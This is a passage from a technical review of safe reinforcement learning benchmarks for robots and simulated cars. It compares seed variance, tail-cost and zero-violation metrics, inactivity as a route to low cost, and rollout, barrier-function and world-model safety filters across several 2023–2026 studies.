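Tomilin and colleagues timed three tasks that exist in both Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX. On their hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task. CRAX reached about 340,000 on the humanoid velocity task and about a million on the other two, because it simulates thousands of copies of a task in parallel on the graphics processor. At 20,000 steps per second, a run of 500 million steps takes about seven hours, so 180 runs in sequence would take 52 days. At a million steps per second, each run takes about eight minutes, and all 180 would take about 25 hours.

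CRAX's full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. With a slow simulator, most research groups have to choose between more seeds, better tuning and more tasks. Their results could then be due to too few seeds, poor tuning or a narrow choice of tasks.

Faster simulation does not settle whether the 2023 rankings hold, however. CRAX's versions of Goal and Push are harder than the originals, so scores from the two suites are not comparable, and its evaluation leaves out CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin and colleagues matched the Ant velocity task closely across the two suites. On that task, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost near 25 in both, although it needed about half as many steps in CRAX.

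### A repeated experiment on MetaDrive

Tetteh and Fleming (September 2026) used much slower simulation. Training PPO-Lagrangian for a million steps on their hardest MetaDrive setting took 4.7 hours, or about 60 steps per second. They still ran ten seeds on that setting and repeated part of the experiment, which makes their study unusually informative about noise.

One study tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, could make PPO-Lagrangian safer. CLIP was used only during training. It compared images of the scene with descriptions of good driving, and the policy received extra reward for a close match. Descriptions of danger were also used in setting the penalty weight, but this had a negligible effect.

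The table gives the share of test episodes that were catastrophes, defined as episodes with a cost above 100. Tetteh and Fleming calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from their training runs and recalculating the difference. They also trained a second set of policies with the same CLIP configuration, using five seeds per MetaDrive setting.

| Task | Runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | Change in points (95% interval) | With CLIP, repeated |
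|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) | 25.2% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) | 21.2% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) | 27.6% |
| Bullet Car Reach | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) | None |

CLIP appeared to improve results on Hard and worsen them on Easy. However, repeat runs of the same method differed from the originals by 7 to 8 points in every MetaDrive setting. If the repeat runs were used instead, the improvement on Hard would shrink from 12.2 points to 4.0, and the small increase on Medium would become a decrease of 4.8.

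Reusing a seed did not remove the variation. The two sets' catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 points on the four Hard seeds they shared. One likely reason is that traffic stayed random during training. In Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne task, where a car follows a walled racetrack, returns also differed by as much as 47% between identically configured reruns.

An experiment with only three of the ten original Hard seeds could have ranked PPO-Lagrangian as safer than its CLIP version. Across all ten, PPO-Lagrangian's catastrophe rate ranged from 14% to 60%, and the CLIP version's from 6% to 40%. There are 120 ways to choose three seeds, and in 12 of them the CLIP version has the higher average catastrophe rate. Depending on the choice, its average is anywhere from 30 points lower to about 7 points higher than PPO-Lagrangian's.

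Test conditions also matter. In an earlier evaluation, Tetteh and Fleming used random traffic, fewer test episodes and one simulator that carried information over between episodes. In that evaluation, the CLIP version seemed to cut catastrophes on Medium from 41% to 26% but made almost no difference on Hard. The final evaluation reversed that pattern. The trained policies also differed between the two evaluations, so the test conditions may not explain the whole change.

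On Bullet Car Reach, the interval is fairly narrow even though the episodes cannot be seeded, so a large benefit from CLIP is unlikely. Training costs would have suggested otherwise, averaging 25.6 with CLIP and 43.0 without it after two million steps. In testing, the same policies had catastrophe rates of 11.3% and 12.5%. Training used randomly sampled actions while testing did not, so the lower training cost was a poor guide to how the finished policy would perform.

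The choice of baseline reversed the result on FormulaOne. The CLIP version had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 18.3% for one set of PPO-Lagrangian runs and 2.5% for another. The second set matched the CLIP runs more closely, since it made the same number of passes over each batch of data and started with the same penalty weight, but it had only two seeds. No policy completed even one of the track's seven stages, so neither comparison is good evidence about safe driving.

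### Which differences survive the noise?

The gap between methods that control cost and those that ignore it holds up, because it is too large to be explained by any plausible variation between seeds. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the budget on all 46 of Ji and colleagues' single-robot tasks. On their velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

Some differences between safe methods also look reliable for a given task and configuration. In CRAX's level 1 Circle task, CRPO scored 114.5 and PPO-Lagrangian 89.9, a gap much larger than the margin of about 5% with ten seeds. The sweeps did not include Circle, so better tuning could still close the gap.

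Repeated experiments give some support to the lead of second-order methods on Goal. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 19.0 in Ji and colleagues' results and 18.5 in OmniSafe's, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 12.5 and 13.0. However, the two teams overlap, and carefully tuning PPO might narrow the gap, as it did on Push.

The direction of CLIP's effect on MetaDrive can also be detected, though its size can't be estimated reliably. On Easy, CLIP did worse than plain PPO-Lagrangian on all three original seeds and in the repeat runs, but three baseline runs are too few to be confident. The evidence is stronger on Hard, where nine of ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with CLIP and the interval excludes zero. Tetteh and Fleming also tried two other wordings of the descriptions with ten seeds each, and the catastrophe rates were 22.2% and 20.4%, again below PPO-Lagrangian's 31.6%. Part of the reduction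 may be because the cars drove less. The Hard comparisons all use the same ten PPO-Lagrangian runs, so bad luck in those runs would make every version of the CLIP method look better.

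## Does a low cost score mean that a policy is safe?

Suppose one policy spends 25 steps inside a hazard in every episode, while another spends 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. Both have an average cost of 25, so both just meet the usual budget, and PPO-Lagrangian would treat them alike.

Whether the two policies are equally safe depends on what a step in the hazard represents. If the hazard is a puddle that slowly rusts the wheels, both policies do the same damage in the long run. If it is a busy road, the first robot enters traffic on every trip, while the second usually stays off the road but occasionally spends a quarter of the trip on it.

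### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how unevenly trained policies spread their cost on Safety-Gymnasium. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and sorted the episode costs from the lowest, C₍₁₎, to the highest, C₍₁₀₀₎. They then averaged the ten highest:

CVaR₀.₁ = (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is 25 for the first policy in the opening example and 250 for the second. Tetteh and Fleming called a policy tail-safe if its CVaR was also within the budget of 25.

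The table shows some of their results. SAC-Lagrangian adds the adaptive cost penalty to SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses past experience. OQ-SAC, their own variant, penalises actions with a high predicted tail cost.

| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
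| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| Ant velocity | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Hopper velocity | OQ-SAC | 2,877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

On the Goal, Button and Push tasks, only three of their results had an average cost within the budget: CPO on PointGoal1 and the two on PointPush1. In all three, the worst tenth of episodes cost three to eight times the budget, and the robot achieved very little. On the velocity tasks, eight results had an average cost within the budget, and in all eight the worst tenth of episodes was also within it, at least when averaged over seeds. A low average cost is therefore much better evidence of safety in the velocity tasks than in navigation.

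Stricter constraints during training did not make policies safe on the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including penalties that respond directly to the costliest recent episodes. On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the constraints tightened, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. They suggest that a policy can limit the cost of its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. In the HalfCheetah velocity task, every OQ-SAC episode they examined was within the cost budget, and returns were high. Episodes that were both safe and high in return were rare on PointButton1.

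The number of hazards also seems to affect the worst-tenth cost. On PointGoal1, OQ-SAC's worst-tenth cost was 41 with one hazard and 177 with eight, at nearly the same return. This test used only one seed.

These tails may be larger than a well-trained policy's, because most of the policies here trained for a million steps, a tenth of the training behind OmniSafe's results. Ji and colleagues got TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost on PointGoal1 down to 22.9, less than half the average here.

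### Ten methods with a budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the budget should be zero where any violation is a catastrophe. They trained ten existing methods with that budget, using five seeds and 20 million steps, and compared them with their own method, SB-TRPO. It requires each update to achieve a fixed share, usually 75%, of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves some room to improve reward. The tasks were the hardest versions of Goal and Push with two robots, Circle with the Car robot, and two velocity tasks. None of the methods used a safety filter.

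They reported two measures besides average reward and cost. For N episodes with returns Rᵢ and costs Cᵢ,

safety probability = (number of episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N

safe reward = (sum of Rᵢ over the episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N

Suppose four episodes have returns of 4, 4, 6 and 10, and the robot touches a hazard in the last two. The average reward is 6, but the safety probability is 50%. The safe reward is only 2 because it counts the unsafe episodes as zero.

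The next table gives results for Goal at level 2. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. CUP first improves the policy and then adjusts it to bring its cost back towards the budget.

| Method | PointGoal2: safety probability | Safe reward | Average cost | CarGoal2: safety probability | Safe reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 8.7 | 89% | −1.9 | 8.5 |
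| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 9.3 | 82% | −0.73 | 13 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 17 | 75% | 0.23 | 16 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 18 | 66% | 1.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 42 | 45% | 1.2 | 54 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 88 | 27% | 1.6 | 86 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 | 110 | 15% | 0.93 | 110 |

C-TRPO and CPO were the safest, though even C-TRPO had a violation in about one episode in nine. Both earned negative rewards, which in Goal means the robot mostly moved away from its targets. In videos of the Car version, Wagner and colleagues saw both methods avoid the area containing the goal and hazards. FOCOPS and CUP earned far more, about 6 to 7 per episode before rewards from unsafe episodes were set to zero, but had a violation in most episodes. SB-TRPO fell in between.

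Violations were often long when they happened. CPO's average cost on PointGoal2 was 9.3, but only 14% of its episodes had any cost, so those episodes averaged about 66. SB-TRPO's unsafe episodes averaged about 56. Both figures are more than twice the budget of 25, even though each method's average over all episodes was well below it.

These results suggest that the navigation tasks are not yet solved. On PointGoal2, seven of the eleven methods had an average cost below 25, so all seven would pass the usual budget test, but their safety probabilities ranged from 68% to 88%. The stricter measure can therefore distinguish between some methods that pass the budget test, but not all of them, because each probability varied by 5 to 8 percentage points between seeds. C-TRPO is clearly safer than SB-TRPO here, but its lead over CPO could be due to chance.

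The other tasks are closer to being solved. FOCOPS had a safety probability of 96% on Car Circle and 100% on the Hopper velocity task, with high rewards on both. As in the tail measurements, failures mostly occur in tasks where the robot has to move among scattered hazards.

A zero budget puts some methods at a disadvantage. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight can never fall, because the average cost can't drop below zero, so a few bad episodes early in training can leave the method permanently overcautious. CPO has a related problem, because it ignores reward whenever it can't find a nearby policy that meets the budget.

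Wagner and colleagues therefore retrained four of the methods with a budget of 15. Safety probability fell sharply in the Swimmer velocity task, with CPO's dropping from 99% to 0.1%, presumably because an allowance of 15 unsafe steps lets the robot break the speed limit briefly in every episode. They concluded that a looser budget can make policies much less safe without a matching gain in reward. However, safe reward is a poor test of the claim about reward, because it must be close to zero when almost every episode includes an unsafe step, however much reward the robot earned.

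On PointGoal2, the looser budget helped some methods considerably. C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its safety probability fell from 88% to 66%, which brought it close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. Some of SB-TRPO's advantage in the main comparison therefore came from testing the other methods with a budget under which they perform badly. TRPO-Lagrangian was an exception, earning slightly less reward and being slightly safer at the looser budget.

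Safety probability also has a weakness, because it counts an episode with one unsafe step the same as an episode with 900. In the opening example, the policy that spends 25 steps in the hazard every episode scores 0%, and the one that occasionally spends 250 steps there scores 90%. The worst-tenth measure ranks them the other way round. To choose between the two measures, a researcher first has to decide whether frequent small violations are worse than rare large ones.

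### Low cost through inactivity

A robot that never moves can have zero cost. It then gets a perfect score on average cost, safety probability and cost in the worst tenth of episodes, so each of these metrics needs to be reported with a measure of progress.

When Tetteh and Fleming tested their CLIP method on the FormulaOne racetrack, they ran policies from six methods at the hardest level for 1,000 episodes in total. No car completed a stage. The table shows the averages for how far the cars travelled, how much closer they got to the first goal, and their cost scores. These averages exclude one untrained policy.

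| Method | Distance travelled | Progress towards goal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.05 | 86 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 39 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP reward | 1.91 | 0.57 | 22 |
| The same, with CLIP also adjusting the penalty weight | 2.14 | 0.55 | 23 |
| The same, with the reward weighted by CLIP's confidence | 2.31 | 0.40 | 16 |

Across the six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with distance travelled and 0.991 with progress. The method with the lowest cost also made the least progress. With CLIP, the car had mostly stopped moving toward its destination, so someone who saw only the cost might wrongly conclude that CLIP had made it safer.

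The correlation of 0.978 overstates how tightly cost follows movement, because it uses only six points and depends heavily on the top two rows. The other four methods travelled similar distances, yet the highest cost among them was 2.5 times the lowest. Across individual episodes, the correlation between distance and cost was only 0.38. Less movement explains much of the difference between PPO and the constrained methods, but little of the difference among the methods that hardly moved.

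MetaDrive has a milder version of the problem. On the Hard setting, the CLIP method's catastrophe rate was 12.2 percentage points lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. But 28.6% of the CLIP method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% of PPO-Lagrangian's. This difference of 23.4 points is nearly twice the difference in catastrophe rates.

Average return is also ambiguous. Its rise from −653 to −468 with CLIP could reflect better driving or more episodes in which the car barely moved, since those have a return near zero. Reporting how often the car reached its destination would help to tell the two explanations apart.

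### Frequency, duration and safety margin

The catastrophe rate is the simplest alternative to average cost. Tetteh and Fleming pair it with the violation rate, the share of episodes that go over budget at all. On MetaDrive Hard, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation rate of 39.2% and a catastrophe rate of 31.6%. About four in five episodes that went over budget therefore went far over it, which neither rate shows alone. But the cutoff for a catastrophe, four times the budget, is arbitrary, and a policy with a cost of 99 in every episode would have a catastrophe rate of zero.

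How far policies exceed the cost budget can also change how two methods compare. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on a task with the Ant robot. A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD (18.4% of episodes versus 35.6%), but its violations were about twice as large, exceeding the budget by about 12 on average versus about 6. Multiplying the rate by the size gives an average excess of about 2.2 per episode for both methods.

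These measures don't capture how cost is distributed within an episode. Entering a hazard briefly 20 times might matter less than staying in it for 20 consecutive steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed a measure of the longest unsafe stretch for use during training. For each episode, they divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average these values over the worst 10% of batches in each third of training.

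On PointCircle1, WCSAC, a version of SAC that constrains the episodes with the highest cost, was unsafe less often than SAC-Lagrangian but stayed unsafe for longer at a time. Its cost per training step was 0.18, about half of SAC-Lagrangian's 0.33. But in the last third of training, its longest unsafe stretches covered 64% of an episode, compared with 21% for SAC-Lagrangian.

Eckel and colleagues also use the measure to compare these methods with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, but it is less reliable for that comparison. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the SAC methods collected one. The highest value among 20 episodes will usually be higher than the value from a single episode, even if the policies are equally safe. A short stretch can also be misleading. In a simple task that Eckel and colleagues designed, TRPO-Lagrangian drove straight through the forbidden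 area and scored well because it took the shortest way across.

All of these measures record what happened in simulation. A policy might narrowly miss an obstacle in every test but hit it when its sensors are slightly wrong. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, tried to measure this margin for error. At each state the robot visits, they assume that every observation could be off by up to 0.01 and calculate guaranteed limits on the speed and turning rate that the policy could then choose. They then simulate the robot's motion for one control interval under each of the nine combinations of lowest, middle and highest speed and turning rate. The state passes if none of the nine leads to a collision. The safety rate is the share of states that pass.

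They tested seven methods on a small wheeled robot among eight cylindrical obstacles, in a simulator outside the three main suites.

| Method | Average cost | Episodes with a collision | States that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, with no constraint | Not reported | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| RCPO, which limits average cost | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA, their method, which limits tail cost | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |

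RCPO had the lowest average cost, but VIA had fewer collisions and a higher safety rate. He et al. conclude that average cost can hide risks that the check reveals. The difference in cost is small compared with the variation across seeds, which is about 1.5 for each method, so the two may not differ in average cost.

The safety rate also tracks collisions poorly in their own results. TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO despite colliding almost four times as often. When they moved VIA to a real robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of trials, but the safety rate stayed almost the same, at 99.2%. One likely reason is that the rate counts states, and an episode that ends in a crash can contain a hundred safe states and only a few dangerous ones, so crashes barely lower it.

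The check has other limits. The guarantee covers the range of possible actions, but the collision test only samples from that range and looks one interval ahead. The calculation took about 2.5 seconds per state, and the policy networks had to be small, with 26 units in each hidden layer. The check could be useful alongside collision counts in a benchmark, but it can't replace them.

### When an average budget is appropriate

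Some harms do add up in the way that average cost assumes. If each unsafe step wears down a tyre by the same amount, the wear over 1,000 trips is 1,000 times the average per trip, even if some trips cause much more wear than others. Wagner and colleagues accept a positive budget for wear and resource use, and give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. This reasoning works well for fuel costs across a fleet but less well for a single battery, because a robot that uses 80% of its charge on average still gets stranded on any trip that needs 120%.

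The hazards in Goal have no physical body, so a researcher could treat them as a source of either wear or danger. A budget of 25 is reasonable for wear. But the usual motivation for this research is danger, such as from robots near people or cars in traffic. For those uses, meeting the budget is not enough to show that a policy is safe.

Zero risk is impossible, so a designer has to accept some rate of failure, and a CMDP can express that rate. If the simulator charges a cost of 1 at the first violation in an episode and nothing afterwards, the average cost equals the probability that an episode contains a violation. A budget of 0.01 then limits that probability to 1 in 100. The algorithms could stay the same, but they would have less feedback to learn from because only the first unsafe step would carry a cost.

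Strict targets also require more testing. If a policy's true violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a researcher needs about 3/p episodes without a violation. That is 300 episodes for a rate of 1%, three times as many as Tetteh and Fleming used for each policy in their tail measurements. A rate of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 episodes, or 30 million steps in Goal, which would take 25 minutes at Safety-Gymnasium's highest measured speed.

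## Can simple controllers or safety filters already solve these tasks?

To judge how hard a task is, researchers need a reference controller, a simple hand-written or filtered controller run on the same task. Comparing trained policies with one another does not show this. If a few lines of code that steer towards the goal and brake near hazards do as well as a trained policy, researchers cannot tell from the task what the training added.

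A robot that never moves can be a useful baseline. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares eleven methods on PointGoal1. The table shows four of them and adds a motionless robot, whose scores follow from the rules of the task because it starts clear of the hazards, nothing at this level moves unless the robot pushes it, and it makes no progress towards the goal.

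| Controller | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.1 | 90 |
| RiskGated, the paper's own method | 5.4 | 37 |
| CPO | −0.1 | 26 |
| PCPO, a relative of CPO | −0.7 | 5.7 |
| Robot that never moves | 0 | 0 |

PCPO was the only one of the eleven methods with an average cost below 25, so it would win under the usual rule, but the motionless robot would beat it on both reward and cost. This suggests that the CPO and PCPO policies here had learned nothing useful, which is easy to miss in a table that contains only trained methods. PointGoal1 still isn't trivial, since Ji and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian policies earned far more reward within the same cost limit.

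### How a rollout filter works

Oh and colleagues gave Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot a filter that looks ahead in simulation. They first trained a fallback policy for 2 million steps, with the sole aim of avoiding violations. At every step of the task itself, the filter works as follows:

1. It simulates the action that the task policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for up to 100 steps.
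3. If the simulated car comes almost to a standstill without a violation, the car takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the car takes the fallback policy's action.

Suppose the car is driving at 1 metre per second towards a pillar, and the fallback policy brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The car needs v²/(2a) = 0.5 metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 0.6 metres from the pillar, the simulated car can take a small step forward and still stop in time, so the filter allows the step. Once another step would leave too little room to stop, the simulated car hits the pillar, so the fallback policy takes over.

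Each approved action leaves the car in a state from which it has a tested way to stop. At the next step, either the new action passes the same test or the car continues with the fallback policy, which worked in the previous simulation. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe if the simulation predicts its motion correctly.

The fallback policy doesn't have to be perfect. Oh and colleagues didn't train it specifically to stop, but it learned to slow down near obstacles or turn on the spot until they were out of sight. If the policy brakes badly, the failure shows up in the simulation and the filter rejects more actions than necessary, which lowers reward but not safety.

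An alternative, the value-based filter, uses a neural network instead of a simulation to estimate whether the current state is safe. It requires less computation, but an error in the network can let a dangerous action through.

### Zero violations on Goal and Circle

Oh and colleagues trained the task policy with SAC, using five seeds on each of two tasks. In Goal, the car had to reach a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In Circle, crossing a wall counted as a violation. With the rollout filter, the car had no violations on either task, even while the task policy was training. All the unfiltered methods that Wagner and colleagues tested on Goal had violations, even after training.

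The value-based filter did not prevent every violation, but there were fewer than with either unfiltered baseline, CPO or plain SAC. For plain SAC, the only deterrent was that a violation ended the episode.

The filter did not reduce the return. On Goal, the filtered policies earned about as much as plain SAC and far more than CPO after 100,000 steps. CPO caught up when Oh and colleagues ran it until its return stopped improving. On Circle, the policy with the rollout filter earned more than plain SAC, and more than CPO even after CPO's extra training. This is probably because the reward in Circle pushes the car towards the wall and the filter prevents the crashes, so more of the training data comes from useful driving.

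The comparison at equal numbers of steps is unfair to CPO. SAC reuses past experience and CPO does not, and 100,000 steps is only 1% of the training behind OmniSafe's results. CPO's networks also had 64 units per hidden layer, compared with 256 for SAC. The results after CPO's extra training are therefore better evidence, and they show a tie on Goal and a lead for the rollout filter on Circle.

The step counts also leave out most of the filter's own use of the simulator. The fallback policy was trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the task policy's budget on Goal, and the count of zero violations excludes any that occurred during that training. Each later step can require 100 more simulated steps, which adds up to as many as 10 million over 100,000 steps, the length of one of OmniSafe's full training runs. In a simulator this only takes more computation, but on a real robot the fallback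 policy's early mistakes could do damage.

Oh and colleagues also used a non-standard version of the Goal task, in which the target, pillars and wall stay in the same places and only the car's starting position is random. A policy could therefore learn one map and reuse it, which the standard version prevents by shuffling the layout. Recent papers such as *SHAPO* (2026) still use the version with random targets, so their Goal scores are not comparable with those of Oh and colleagues.

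The result still weakens the case for using tasks like these to rank methods by safety. Once a filter removes every violation, policies differ only in how fast and how well they do the task.

### Why it helps that the car can stop

The filter's guarantee depends on a stationary car being safe. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) describes an extreme case of this advantage, in which a system stays safe even when the controller does nothing, and calls such systems passively safe. They make weak tests because even a crude safety rule works on them.

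Kim tested a crude rule on a disc-shaped robot among ten fixed obstacles in a square 10 metres wide. The rule forbids any command that would put the robot inside an obstacle one or two time steps later, depending on the kind of robot. The robot had no collisions in 100 trials when the controller could set its velocity directly, but it collided in 87% to 93% of trials when the controller could set only its acceleration, so that it had momentum.

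The crude rule fails because it detects collisions far too late for the robot to brake. At 3 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop, but it covers only about 6 centimetres in two time steps of Kim's simulation (0.02 seconds).

Kim also tried a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle as the gap shrinks. It prevented every collision in these trials with cautious settings, but allowed collisions in up to 82% of them with the most aggressive settings. A filter that works on one robot can therefore fail on another, or on the same robot with different settings.

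Safety-Gymnasium's wheeled robots have momentum, so the crude rule would not be enough for them. But a filter that predicts the robot's motion until it stops can work wherever the hazards stay still. Of the 46 single-robot tasks that Ji and colleagues tested, only the ten Button tasks have obstacles that move by themselves and could hit a stationary robot, as traffic can in MetaDrive. In the other 36, a robot that stands still should incur no cost. Legged robots are harder to filter because they need a fallback policy that can stop them without a dangerous stumble.

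*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) also includes a guaranteed safe action, an emergency option called Shield, in both a grid world and a task called CarGoal. Its method had zero violations in both tasks, while the two learned methods in the comparison had high violation rates. Some of that gap may reflect how well each method used Shield, but zero violations were possible only because the designer had included it.

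### Direct controllers among still and moving obstacles

A navigating robot has to reach its destination as well as avoid collisions. *OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani et al., 2026) compares learned and direct approaches in its own simulator. All the approaches use model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short stretch of movement (here 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds), carries out the first step and plans again.

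The direct controllers planned towards the final goal. OASIS added a policy, trained with SAC, that chose intermediate targets for the controller. The policy's input included whether the controller had recently failed to find a valid plan. The table gives the percentage of 100 episodes in which the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Scenario | Obstacles: still, moving | Direct | Direct with barrier function | OASIS |
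|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static slalom | 6, 0 | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Nominal mixed | 3, 3 | 73% | 82% | 96% |
| Noisy | 3, 4 | 54% | 61% | 77% |
| Dense-6 | 4, 6 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| Dense-7 | 4, 7 | 49% | 43% | 56% |

The static slalom could not show any benefit from learning. Five of the seven methods that Hajizadeh and colleagues tested scored between 98% and 100% there, including a direct controller with no learned part. The barrier function did help, since the direct controller failed a third of the time without it.

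The methods differed more when obstacles moved. Over all five scenarios, OASIS succeeded in 77.4% of episodes and the direct controller with a barrier function in 68.4%. With 500 episodes each, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13-point gap in Dense-7 is less certain, because the 95% margin of error for a difference between two sets of 100 independent episodes is about 14 points. The barrier function may have hurt the direct controller there. Hajizadeh and colleagues suggest that a short planning horizon can lead the controller into places where it can't satisfy every constraint at once.

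Kim's simulations with moving obstacles were also hard to solve. With 20 obstacles, a trained policy collided in 19.4% of episodes, and adding a filter based on a barrier function reduced this only to 10.8%. The robot could change its velocity directly, so momentum did not cause the collisions.

However, static obstacles are not always easy. *BIG-CBF* (2026) tested a new method and several classical controllers in a scene cluttered with them. The new method succeeded in every episode, while four of the classical controllers never did. One of the four used an artificial potential field, in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Another classical controller, which compares many short movements and picks the best, succeeded in 68% of episodes. In a corridor where the robot met others, all the comparison methods scored 100% and the new one 98%.

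Every method in *BIG-CBF* used the same final safety filter, so many of the failures were probably robots that got stuck. A robot that brakes in front of an obstacle is safe but still has to find a way around it, so a filter that prevents violations would not solve Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task on its own. A benchmark could measure how much a trained policy improves on a simple planner when both use the same filter.

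### Agents that learn their own simulator

A filter or planner that can learn to predict what will happen does not need access to the true simulator. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains a world model, a neural network that predicts future states, rewards and costs from past observations and planned actions.

One version of SafeDreamer uses the world model to plan at every step. The planner samples many action sequences and predicts the reward and cost of each. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, it selects the ones among them with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it selects the ones with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the selected ones and repeats the process. After several rounds, it carries out only the first action of the final plan.

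A plan covers far fewer steps than an episode, so the planner scales its cost up:

estimated episode cost = (predicted cost of the plan / H) × L

where H is the number of steps in the plan and L is the number in an episode. For example, a 15-step plan with a predicted cost of 0.3 corresponds to a cost of 20 over 1,000 steps. Another version uses the world model only to train a policy, which can then act without this slow planning.

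Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, both with the usual numerical sensors and with camera images alone. The high worst-tenth costs that Tetteh and Fleming measured on navigation tasks may therefore be due more to the methods they trained than to the difficulty of the tasks. However, an average near zero could still hide rare bad episodes.

Inaccurate predictions also limit safety. Huang and colleagues attribute the violations of earlier model-based agents partly to errors in predicting which states are safe. *Sim2CBF* (2026) tries to allow for such errors with a filter that runs 50 simulations in a learned world model before correcting an action. It tested the filter on a simulated car that has to steer past an obstacle, using a very simple controller that steers according to how far the car's heading is from the desired direction and how quickly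 that error is changing. A neural filter trained in advance had the highest success rate, ahead of the simulation-based filter.

A learned model can reduce harm during training too. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines one with a safety filter. Its method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, and matched PPO-Lagrangian's return on a walking task. The paper's two tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart, don't test navigation.

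### Do these controllers have an unfair advantage?

The usual objection is that such controllers rely on knowledge that a learning agent doesn't have. *Learn With Imagination* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that safe control methods need strong prior knowledge of how a system moves, which is usually hard to obtain.

The objection applies to some parts of Oh and colleagues' filter more than others. In Goal, the filter measured danger using the same kind of lidar readings that the policy receives. It converted each reading z, where 1 means very close, into a distance of (1 − z) × 3 metres, so a reading of 0.9 meant 30 centimetres. But in Circle, it used the car's true position and the walls' locations. In both tasks, it could also simulate the car's motion more precisely than any engineer could simulate a real car's, and it relied on the designer's knowledge that a stationary car is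 safe.

A learning agent can also learn where obstacles are without observing them. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) compared a classical planner, which was given the exact positions and sizes of the pillars a robot had to avoid, with trained policies that could not observe the pillars. On the same 50 goals, the planner never collided and had a 90% success rate for every pillar size. The best trained policies averaged 94.3% success for most sizes and 89.4% for the largest. Policies can avoid pillars they can't observe only if the positions are predictable, so during training these policies must have learned roughly where the pillars were.

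That experiment also shows how little code the safety part can require once the pillars have been located, which was the hard part. With its repulsion from the pillars switched off, the planner still reached 90% of the goals but collided in every episode. With repulsion on, it avoided every collision, even when the repulsion strength varied from 0.01 to 100.

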